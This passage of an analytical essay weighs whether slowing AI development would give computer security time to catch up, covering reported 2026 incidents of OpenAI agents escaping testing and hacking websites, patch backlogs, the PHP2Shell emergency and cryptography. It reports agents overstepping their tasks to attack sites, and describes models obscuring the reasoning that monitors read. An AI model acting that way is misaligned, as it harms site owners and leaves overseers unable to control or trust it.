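More affected sites came to light in September, mostly through Transluce, an independent AI research lab. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) covered the lab's findings of undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. OpenAI's agents might still have been active that month, possibly against a cryptocurrency exchange. If so, that would reflect worse on the company than its July mistakes, because it had spent August explaining how it had tightened its controls.

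The next day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had visited two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and used Census Bureau data. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reported that the agents had read only public information, as far as the company could tell. Transluce separately found that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not known about the government incidents when they happened, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), and Altman conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing such cases.

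In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover and disclose them. So when OpenAI said on July 28 that it had found nothing else of comparable severity, at best it had not found these incidents yet. The Hugging Face break-in was clearly not the only time agents went beyond their instructions, although no other disclosed case seems to have involved hundreds of agents working together.

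### California's lawsuit

On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that the break-in resulted from negligence. Altman had called it "extremely sci-fi". Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses such talk as "science fiction fantasies". It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

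Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a "public nuisance" under state law because it could endanger the public and critical infrastructure. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Pennsylvania's attorney general had also joined a coalition of 15 states that blamed inadequate safeguards and demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly describes OpenAI's experimental model as "released".

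Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The number apparently comes from OpenAI. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, cites the complaint as saying that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents "over 80 times" during testing. Without a list of the cases, outsiders can't tell how many were as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

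OpenAI can contest allegations in the complaint, and one of them seems to conflict with the company's account. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's August timeline, the company's own alert came first and its call to Hugging Face followed, though OpenAI was days late in both versions.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That is a poor excuse for leaving the monitoring off, but it fits the AISI findings. It also helps Altman's argument more than OpenAI's legal position, because a problem that all the labs share is a better reason for the whole field to slow down than one company's mistake.

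Bonta's own evidence also helps Altman in one respect. Boone reported that the complaint cites OpenAI research which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If so, OpenAI would have to keep improving its supervision just to stay as safe as before, and the faster its models advanced, the less time it would have to do so.

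## How a slower pace could give computer security time to catch up

Well before the break-in, Altman was arguing that AI companies could not keep the world safe by themselves. In January 2026 he told developers that AI security had to move "from one of blocking to one of resilience", as Tarre reported in *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (2026). Blocking means a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, or keeps certain people from using it. Altman didn't expect this to work indefinitely as powerful models spread. Resilience means society can cope with misuse when it happens. He was talking mainly about biological threats, but the idea suits computer security at least as well, since patched servers are harder to break into even if a chatbot helps the attacker.

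On April 6, the day before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Axios (2026) published an interview with Altman. The interviewer said that people at AI companies feared a "world-shaking" cyberattack, and Altman said that one was "totally possible" that year. His own prediction was milder, and he expected "significant threats we have to mitigate" within the next year. In the video of the interview, Axios' *OpenAI’s warning*, he also said that avoiding the worst would take "a tremendous amount of work" and that making one AI model safe would not be enough. Security companies, the big software platforms and governments would have to use AI to secure their systems quickly, and someone would have to do the same for the open-source software those systems rely on.

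That month OpenAI published a plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which called for "controlled acceleration", meaning getting strong models to trusted defenders quickly, with safeguards against misuse. Altman didn't suggest slowing AI down. "Attackers will not wait," OpenAI wrote. So Altman already saw defenders as in a race, and the break-in seems to have persuaded him that speeding them up might not be enough.

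### From a flaw to a repaired computer

Suppose defenders have extra time to deal with a security flaw in a free, open-source library that thousands of products use to read image files.

1. Someone finds the flaw. This could be a security researcher, one of the library's maintainers or an attacker, and any of them may be using AI. Nobody may notice it for decades, as with the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD.
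2. The finder reports it, usually in private, to the maintainers. They have to reproduce the problem and separate real reports from mistaken ones, which takes longer as more reports arrive.
3. The maintainers write a patch and test that it doesn't break anything else. For an open-source library, this may be the spare-time work of a few volunteers.
4. The maintainers release the patch. Every company that built the library into a product then has to release an update of its own.
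5. The owner of each computer installs the update. A hospital may have to test it first and then find an hour when it can switch the system off.

If an attacker finds the flaw first, steps two to five can't begin until a defender notices. A computer's exposure window starts when attackers can use a flaw and ends when the owner installs the patch, so it ends on different days for different computers.

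Attacks often begin before a patch exists. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* cites figures from Google's threat researchers on how long after a patch's release attackers start using the flaw it fixes. The average was minus one day in 2024 and minus seven days in 2025, so in 2025 attacks began on average a week before the patch. These figures cover only flaws that attackers did use, and a few long-running secret attacks could pull the average down, so most flaws are probably not attacked before a patch exists. But releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new, work out what the flaw was, and attack everyone who hasn't updated.

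Delays build up when reports of flaws arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, such backlogs forced two flaw-reporting programmes to close, one for the widely used data-transfer tool cURL and the other at the security company HackerOne.

The last step, patching, is the best measured. The 2026 edition of the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches covers how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers. Owners have the most reason to fix these flaws quickly, but CyberScoop reported that the median time to patch one fully rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. Organisations fully patched only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38%.

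Extra time helps defenders even if they don't fix every flaw. *Has OpenAI already quietly hit pause on some AI development?* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a fuller version of Altman's podcast remarks, in which he spoke of having to secure OpenAI's sandboxes "in a world of multiple zero days being chained together". An attack that chains four flaws fails if the defender has fixed one of them, unless the attacker can find a substitute.

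### What a delay is worth

An invented example shows how much a delay could matter. Suppose a patch for a flaw is ready on day zero, and owners install it on half of the remaining unpatched systems every 30 days. The share still exposed after t days is then 2^(-t/30), which is 72% after 14 days, 50% after 30 and 12.5% after 90.

Suppose that there are 1,000 such systems, and that criminals can't exploit the flaw until they get a more capable AI model. If they get it on day 14, about 724 systems are open to attack. If slower AI development delays this until day 90, only 125 are still open to attack. The 76-day delay protects about 600 systems. A second delay of the same length would protect only about 100 more, because so few would be left. In this example, most of the benefit comes early, which favours a moderate slowdown over a very long one.

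Real patching is less regular. *Qualys TRU Research Finds Manual Remediation Can’t Keep Up*, a Qualys press release published by Einsteinz, reports that 85% of vulnerable systems were unpatched when the flaw became public, 33% at 21 days and 12% after 90 days. The last figure almost matches the invented one, but the decline was faster at first and then slowed. If the days run from disclosure, the number of unpatched systems halved about every 15 days until day 21, then took about 47 days to halve. A delay of three weeks would therefore help more than the invented curve suggests, and each month after that would help less.

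Many of the owners Altman should worry about most are probably among the slowest to patch. OpenAI's April plan mentioned ageing systems, some of which their makers no longer support. Those unsupported systems get no new patches, so extra time won't make them safer unless someone uses it to replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

### When repairs can't keep up

The calculation above assumes that the patch already exists. If maintainers are overwhelmed, it may not, and then a delay may achieve much less.

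In another invented case, researchers and AI models find 100 flaws a week in a large body of software, and the maintainers can fix 60. The backlog grows by 40 a week, so after half a year 1,040 flaws are waiting for a patch. Holding back new models doesn't change this, because the ones already in use go on finding 100 flaws a week. To stop the backlog from growing, the maintainers would have to fix 100 a week, and at 140 they would clear the 1,040 in another half-year.

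Existing models might eventually run out of flaws that they can find. If this software contained 5,000 of them, the finders would need 50 weeks to list them all and the maintainers about 83 weeks to fix them, provided that programmers added no new ones. More than a year and a half is a very long time to go without a stronger model. If one arrived in week 20, it would start finding flaws that the existing models couldn't, when the maintainers had fixed less than a quarter of the original 5,000.

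A flaw that only defenders know about is no more dangerous than it was before they found it, so a long list of unfixed flaws isn't in itself a sign of greater danger. Fixing them becomes urgent when attackers have a model that can find the same flaws.

The last step of the repair chain already has a similar backlog. Verizon's study drew on more than a billion anonymised records from Qualys, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Qualys data shows vulnerability backlog widening sharply*. The records count instances (one flaw on one machine) and again cover only flaws on the government's list. Over four years, instances rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. According to Qualys' *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. (Verizon's 43 days is much longer, probably because it runs until an organisation has repaired every affected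 machine.) Yet the number of instances still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million.

If those figures cover the same years, the share still open after 28 days fell from about 45% to 35%. Defenders got better at patching, but their backlog still grew almost sixfold. The last year of the data was particularly bad. Security Point Break (2026) reported that instances rose by 78%, while the number that organisations had fixed proactively rose by only about 30%.

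Part of the increase could come from Qualys scanning more machines, or from the government's list getting longer. Qualys also sells software for managing vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in making repair by hand look hopeless. But the data are from 2025, before Mythos, so if anything they understate the load AI has since put on defenders. Tenable, which also sells security software, warned that the burden "could become truly unmanageable" if AI finds flaws faster than organisations can patch them.

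This weakens Altman's argument but doesn't defeat it. Pacing can prevent another jump in the number of newly found flaws, but it can't supply more maintainers or get a hospital to switch off its systems for an hour. It would work much better alongside funding for repairs.

### Slowing everyone, or giving defenders a head start

Altman's July remark and OpenAI's April plan describe different ways to give defenders time. If developers pace training, defenders can repair the flaws that present models can find before anyone, including attackers, has a stronger one. With staged access, a developer trains the stronger model and gives it to chosen defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

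If a developer waits to build a model, nobody can steal or leak it in the meantime, and the developer doesn't have to choose who deserves protection first. But defenders can't look for flaws that only the next model will be able to find, so they will face a new batch of flaws when it arrives. Some defenses would still help then, such as offline backups, which are useful whichever flaw let the attacker in, and dividing a network into separate parts, which limits how far an intruder can get.

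For pacing to work, enough developers have to hold back that attackers can't get the stronger model elsewhere. Defenders also have to use the time to make repairs.

Staged access lets defenders search for exactly the flaws that the stronger model can find, but it can fail in more ways. The developer must keep thieves out and make sure that its chosen users are honest. OpenAI's plan therefore required stricter vetting and monitoring for users who get more powerful or less restricted models. The help also has to reach people outside the programme. OpenAI acknowledged that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities couldn't run such models themselves, and proposed to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. It criticised limiting these models to "a very small number of approved partners", which seems to be aimed at Project Glasswing, although the plan doesn't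 name it.

A head start also has to last long enough for owners to install the patches. Suppose defenders get the model 30 days before everyone else, the longest that Trump's June order lets the government have a model before other trusted partners. If they take 14 days to find a flaw and release a patch, owners have 16 days left to install it. At the invented rate used earlier, 69% of systems would still be exposed when the model became public. A month would help protect a few cloud companies that can update their own servers overnight, but it is not nearly enough for everyone else.

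Both approaches depend on attackers lacking an equivalent model. OpenAI wrote in April that AI with advanced cyber abilities would "almost certainly" become available worldwide, partly because open-weight models keep improving. If a developer withheld a finished model for ten months but criminals could get a comparable one after four, defenders with access would have only a four-month lead. After that, the restriction would mostly hurt defenders without access to the model.

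Pacing works a little better at first. If the leading developers stop and others catch up, attackers get AI that defenders have already been using for months. Defenders lose that head start if the others then move past the leaders.

Neither approach does much to stop criminals who use older tools. OpenAI pointed out that attackers don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm, because many of their targets run old or unpatched software. Those targets are already vulnerable, and the only remedy is to repair or replace the software.

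Developers could also combine the two approaches by giving defenders the strongest existing model and delaying the training of the next one. Altman's comments fit this combination, although he never described it explicitly.

### Whether defenders need the stronger models

If stronger models are better at finding and fixing security flaws, slowing AI development also delays defenders' access to those models. How much this hurts defenders depends on which steps of the repair process the models would speed up.

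In the invented example of 100 flaws found and 60 fixed each week, suppose a new model doubles the number found to 200. The maintainers would have to fix 160 a week, more than two and a half times as many as before, to keep the backlog from growing faster. A model that writes and tests patches as skilfully as it finds flaws might manage that. It would help less with installing the patches, because old equipment, cautious managers and systems that can't easily be switched off cause many of the delays. The outcome also depends partly on who else has the model, because attackers can exploit flaws before the patches are installed.

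In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted much of this objection and still asked for slowdowns. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he called the need to defend against other AI the strongest argument he saw for training much smarter models quickly. He thought defenders would need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time, and to invent new protections. He wrote that there was now "a narrow window to use the best available models" to tighten the security of critical systems.

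His case for slowing down depends on defenders having AI that is aligned as well as powerful, a condition the objection leaves out. Aligned AI tries to do the right thing by human standards, and Pachocki doubted that developers could be sure of this for much longer. Models can fail to apply what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. He wrote that the agents in the Hugging Face attack followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that were clearly outside their task.

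OpenAI's main check on such behaviour is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise some of those messages in training, which may teach models to tidy up what they write. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing out their reasoning at all.

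This is a good but limited answer to the objection. A power company would be foolish to give a model unrestricted access to its network if nobody could tell what the model was doing, however many flaws it found. The break-in showed that agents skilled enough to defend a system can also attack one without being asked.

Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) (roughly, "We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us"), a commentary that the Chinese business site republished three days later, says that Pachocki contradicts himself. It argues that someone who says both that he must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down can act only on the first claim. This is somewhat unfair, because Pachocki called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" and wrote that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling "as needed". But he didn't say what would make it necessary, and TechRepublic's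 *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) noted that the essay announced no immediate slowdown.

The commentary's other complaint is harder to answer. Pachocki wants to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment, which means relying on a system that people don't fully understand to help them understand such systems. He admitted that a satisfactory theory of how models generalise seemed unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore needs stronger models for safety research as well as for defence, and a long slowdown would delay both. (The commentary has an agenda of its own, as it urges China not to slow down.)

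The essay supports Altman's July argument only in part. If there is little time to secure critical systems because stronger models are coming, slower development would allow more. But Pachocki wanted developers to hold back until they could show that their models were safe, not to give hospitals time to install patches. His position is closer to what Altman told Axios that month than to Altman's July argument.

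Defenders are far from exhausting the models they already have, so the objection is also weaker than it first looks for computer security. A developer that held back its next model could use the computing power it saved to run its current one for maintainers, writing and testing patches for flaws already on their lists. Defenders would miss whatever the stronger model might have found, but with 184 million known problems still open after four weeks, finding more is probably not their most pressing need.

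## What defenders did in the months that followed

Defenders' work in the second half of 2026 gives a rough idea of how they would use the time Altman had asked for to harden systems. They had months of warning, new AI tools and some new money. Developers kept releasing stronger models, so nobody can know how defenders would have fared in a slower year, but it is possible to see where they got stuck.

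### Plans, a coalition and a letter

OpenAI's plan predated Altman's remark by three months. The April document that called for "controlled acceleration" has five parts, which OpenAI calls pillars:

- Give trusted defenders strong models. OpenAI already had a programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, with tiers that run from people securing their own code to organisations that can protect many others. Among industries, finance came first.
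- Coordinate government and industry, ideally through a real-time hub that the government would lead. AI labs would also warn one another faster about abuse.
- Protect the models themselves from thieves, leaks and disloyal staff.
- Watch how customers use the models after release, and restrict or remove access if the risk rises.
- Help ordinary people protect themselves. ChatGPT users were already sending more than 15 million messages a month to ask whether something was a scam.

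Most of this helps defenders find flaws or notice attackers. The plan offers much less to the people who write and install patches. A short passage promises support for open-source maintainers and ends by calling a more secure ecosystem "in everyone's interest", the phrase Altman used about pacing in July. The same part of the plan promised better monitoring and stronger separation of OpenAI's own sensitive systems, but a month later the company's agents were using unauthorised message boards.

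On July 27, the day before Altman's podcast interview came out, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a coalition with Adobe, the security company CrowdStrike and several others to develop tools for AI safety and cybersecurity. NDTV linked the move to alarm over the Hugging Face break-in. The announcement provided no immediate protection, though such tools could help at any stage of a repair.

A month later, on August 27, OpenAI and more than 100 organisations published an open letter calling for a public effort against AI hacking. The letter came a day after OpenAI and METR published their accounts of the break-in, and the timing drew some criticism. AppleInsider's *Sam Altman needs to put up or shut up about AI hacking* (2026) called the appeal "tone-deaf" because the companies asking for help had created the problem.

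The complaint is fair about who is to blame. But while OpenAI could, and perhaps should, pay for a patch, it can't install one on a hospital's server.

### More flaws, and very uneven repairs

By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded worldwide that year, over twice the total for all of 2025. The French technology site Clubic reported this in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, citing the security firm VulnCheck, which attributes most of the increase to AI. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

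The share held steady, but the number of flaws attackers used may have roughly doubled. The share comes to about 1,400 flaws in 2026, and it would have been fewer than 700 in 2025 if that year's total was less than half as large. The 2026 figure also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and attackers may still exploit flaws recorded in the autumn.

Owners who could tell early which of the 100,000 flaws attackers would use could concentrate on those and ignore most of the others for a while.

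Some companies fixed flaws unusually fast. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft had fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume. Microsoft employs many engineers and controls the code it repairs. It also bundles its fixes, so customers don't have to install each one separately. They still have to install the bundle, though, and the count of fixes doesn't show how many customers did.

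Maintainers who received reports from Anthropic seem to have had a much harder time. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) described a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 reported to maintainers.

The true figure is probably higher, since a ledger can lag behind repairs, some reports were recent, and others may have been duplicates or mistakes. But even if maintainers had fixed five times as many as the ledger showed, nearly four in five reports would still have been waiting. In April, Anthropic had presented its head start for defenders as a race to find and fix flaws first. By November, defenders had found far more flaws than had been fixed, and fixing them was the bottleneck.

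Microsoft had shown that it could produce patches in bulk, so the slow step for it was more likely installation. The contrast suggests that the speed of repair depends heavily on money and staff, and that extra time does not automatically provide either.

### PHP before the leak

One emergency in October shows the whole process, from the first suspicion of a flaw to attacks on servers that nobody had updated. PHP is a free programming language used by about 70% of websites. On October 21 its developers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade.

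The developers had had a rough idea of one of them since 2024, when PHP went through its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the auditors' findings, a developer saw signs of another problem, in the way PHP manages memory. The security team could imagine an attack, but nobody found a practical one, and clearer dangers took priority.

The team still tried to fix it. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes several competing repairs, each with a drawback. One would have broken existing software, another might have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and a third would have required changes to thousands of add-ons written by other people. The team worked by consensus and was afraid of choosing badly, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

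The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that pays for much of PHP's development, gave an unusually frank account in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), which blames the delay on the team's decision process and lack of resources.

For nearly two years, PHP's developers knew roughly where the problem lay and knew of no working attack, but they didn't produce a patch. This is awkward for Altman's argument, because defenders can hardly expect extra time under better conditions.

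AI-assisted research then made the problem from 2024 urgent. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, two days after Altman's podcast interview came out, as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On August 11, a Calif researcher reported a practical attack based on the problem, and OpenAI independently reported the underlying flaw the same day. The security company Wiz found further ways to attack it later in August, and OpenAI found more in September.

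It is hard to read that sequence without concluding that the flaw was ripe for discovery. If two teams could reach it on the same day, a capable criminal with similar tools could probably have reached it that summer as well. (The Foundation had already had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the later reports with making the full danger clear. A single scan by a strong model evidently doesn't settle whether software is safe.)

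From August 11 the repair was the top priority. The Foundation paid several people to work on it full time, and by the end they were working around the clock, including weekends. The public release came 71 days after that report. The same people were also dealing with many other reports. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who judge a report only after one of them has read it and tried to reproduce the problem. Between July 1 and mid-October the group published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

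AI helped the team check reports and group those with the same cause. A person still made every decision and worked on every patch. That is probably wise for code that most of the web depends on, but it means that stronger models create more work for the team without speeding up the slowest part much.

### The leak and the rush to patch

The fix was due for release on October 22. Two days earlier, at around 15:00 UTC, the flaws' official identification numbers began circulating online with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score, but no technical details. The PHP team moved the release to October 21. It couldn't publish immediately because distributors were still preparing the installable packages they make from PHP's code. About five hours after the first leak, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread.

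At least one attacker tried to exploit the flaws before owners could do anything to protect their systems. Amazon recorded an attempt on October 17, four days before the patches, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Someone who knew about the flaws may have talked, or an attacker may have found them independently.

Some organisations protected their systems by shutting them down or limiting access, which works but which few can do for long. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes pre-emptive website shutdowns. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, and Japanese banks and airlines took services offline.

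The day was confusing for everyone else. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that operators spent it working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) noted that some of the packages came from a volunteer, Ondřej Surý.

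Many servers couldn't get an official fix because PHP's developers support only the newer versions. The day before the release, the scanning company Modat counted which versions were in use. Its *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) found about 4.4 million PHP services on the open internet. Of those whose version Modat could read, about 79% ran an unsupported one. PHP 7.4, which lost support in 2022, accounted for almost as many services as all the supported versions combined.

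Even owners with supported versions were slow to update. When Modat ran its scan, PHP's previous release was 26 days old, and Modat's counts imply that only about 14% of services on supported versions were running it.

These numbers probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some Linux distributors repair old versions of PHP themselves, and may do so without changing the version number that a scanner detects. Modat also sells this kind of data. But only an enormous number of such hidden repairs would change the basic finding that most of these servers had stopped receiving patches from PHP's developers years earlier.

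### Why the worst did not happen

Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said that its network had seen thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. But Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen an attempt succeed. The deputy head of Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, said that officials had expected attackers to move much faster.

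Four days later there was still no publicly known victim. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that PHP2Shell was used in an attack on a European government agency, because it couldn't confirm the connection. But attempts were rising. Researchers in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 from over 600 internet addresses, 171 of which had gone beyond probing and were sending malicious code.

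Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on unpatched decoy servers. He had deliberately made them easy targets, so the break-ins showed that real attackers could use the flaw, but not that they could use it reliably. The security firm Trail of Bits had a stronger attack, which it kept private. Its chief executive said the attack worked against standard configurations.

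In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm over the whole of what some people were calling "Black October" had been overdone. Given what people knew on October 21, the alarm seems justified. A researcher at the startup Tolmo told CNBC that his team had built a working attack in less than a day, so it was reasonable to expect criminals to build one within the week.

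The outcome was not a victory for hardening, however. Emergency patching and shutdowns surely protected some important sites, but they can't have protected the huge number of old servers that stayed online unpatched. If the flaws really had been in PHP for more than a decade, most of those servers probably had them. The likeliest reason they survived is that the attack was difficult to carry out reliably. That was luck for the defenders, and a better model might remove the difficulty.

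Another serious flaw in PHP became public two days after the October patches, and almost four weeks passed before PHP's developers were ready to release a fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On November 19 they fixed seven critical vulnerabilities. One existed because the October repair had been incomplete, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

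Finding the flaw in 2024 achieved very little, because PHP did not fix it until October 21 and installing the fix on most of the servers was slow after that.

Slower AI development would have helped during one period, the ten weeks when the Foundation was working on the patch and an attacker with a good enough model could have found the same flaw. It would have done almost nothing for servers that had not been updated since 2022. PHP's developers also finished the repair only after AI-assisted researchers had shown them a working attack, so the fix might have stayed stalled if AI had progressed more slowly.

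### What Altman made of it

On October 29, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), Altman discussed what the host, John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called "PHP week". Collison asked why it had taken so long to find the bugs. Altman answered that the models were still improving fairly rapidly and that people "just hadn't really used them to go look at everything out there". He expected the search to turn up many more serious vulnerabilities than even people who followed the subject closely were predicting.

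That explanation leaves out the PHP Foundation's admission that a developer had noticed one of the flaws two years earlier, and that the difficulty since then had been fixing it. The additional searching that Altman's answer suggests would have added to the backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed.

Altman was more persuasive about what should come next. Collison suggested that repairing software might matter less than changing how people design it, and Altman agreed, saying he expected "a completely new sort of model of how we make systems and networks". Days earlier, at Stanford, he had said more bluntly that he no longer believed anyone could "just patch all the bugs", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI May Find Hardware Bugs, and Patching May Not Suffice* (2026). He also warned there that AI might find weaknesses in hardware, which can be much harder to repair than software because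 the owner may have to replace the machine.

If he is right, the time he asked for in July has to be much longer than patching alone would take. Replacing operating systems, routers and applications with safer designs could take many years, and every owner would have to switch. Altman answered that AI makes such rebuilding possible, "maybe soon". That is in tension with pacing, because the biggest improvement in security would then depend on AI that may not be good enough yet.

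Collison also asked whether training models specifically for cyber tasks had been a mistake. He compared the industry to a *Saturday Night Live* joke along the lines of "we urge you, to urge us to stop". Altman said the joke was funny because it was true, and that people could reasonably ask of such training, "who asked for this?" He also expressed a broader regret that AI companies had explained badly why the technology's benefits were worth its dangers.

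The question deserved more attention than it got. Collison's premise was that models' skill at hacking was not entirely accidental. If so, developers could pace that one skill and carry on with everything else, which would sacrifice much less than slowing all of AI. This might not work very well, since a model that is very good with code will also be good at finding flaws in it. Defenders would also lose some of the help that found PHP2Shell. Still, the proposal is more precise than anything Altman said in July.

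The episode also has a chapter of about 80 seconds headed "Cyber Blue". The name presumably refers to defence, since security people call defenders the blue team. A longer chapter on sandboxing follows. Three months after OpenAI's agents had got out of a sandbox, the episode's summary called the sandboxing of superhuman models "an unsolved safety dilemma".

### Cryptography

A weakness in cryptography could take longer to deal with than anything in the PHP case. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves that a payment or software update is genuine. A patch can correct a programmer's mistake in the code, but if the method itself is weak, cryptographers have to design or choose another one, agree on a standard and get it into every product that used the old one. Two computers can't switch until both support the replacement. Even after everyone has switched, an eavesdropper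 who recorded secret messages years ago may still be able to read them.

The slow retirement of SHA-1, a method for checking that data hasn't changed, is a discouraging precedent. Researchers published a theoretical attack on it in 2005, and the US standards agency NIST has set a deadline of the end of 2030 for phasing it out.

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted a small team to carry out any further work in coordination with it. The request was to pause one area of research, which is much narrower than pacing the "rate of AI development", as Altman had argued for.

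The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. On December 5 they published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Outsiders cannot yet check the reassurance because the companies are withholding the necessary details.

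*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argued against slowing the research. Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure, but said nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The PHP case supports her point, since two teams reported the same flaw on the same day. Researchers will also have to find replacements for whatever turns out to be weak, and it is difficult to see how they could do that without studying the subject.

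The NSA's request still has some merit. If OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of everyone else, each month without new attacks gives banks and software companies time to prepare. But this works only if somebody tells them what to prepare for, which can't happen if the secret stays with a small team. The agency also has mixed motives, because it gathers intelligence by breaking other people's codes and might benefit from weaknesses that few people know about.

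Continuing the research and disclosing its findings carefully therefore seems like the better option, though the case for it would be weaker if the flaws proved easy to exploit and very slow to fix. As with PHP, finding flaws doesn't appear to be what holds defenders back. If the flaws are in the methods themselves, defenders may have to wait for a replacement and then spend years installing it, and even a generous slowdown in AI would cover only part of that time.

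## Whether pacing is in everyone's interest

When Altman told reporters on July 29 that pacing was "in everyone's interest", he may have meant that everybody would be better off if all the leading developers slowed down than if none did. This is plausible, and most of the people who agreed with him that week seem to have meant the same. A stronger claim is that each developer would gain by slowing down whatever its rivals did. If that were true, every lab would already be pacing, and Altman would have had little need to raise the subject at the White House. Taken literally, his words mean that nobody would lose, which is hard to believe of any policy that delays something people want.

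### Two labs and some invented numbers

Suppose two labs, A and B, must each choose between pacing and racing. The numbers below are invented and stand for everything a lab cares about, including money, influence and safety.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Either way, A gets one more point by racing, and B is in the same position. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced. Even if they agreed to pace, each would be tempted to cheat. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI labs in July.

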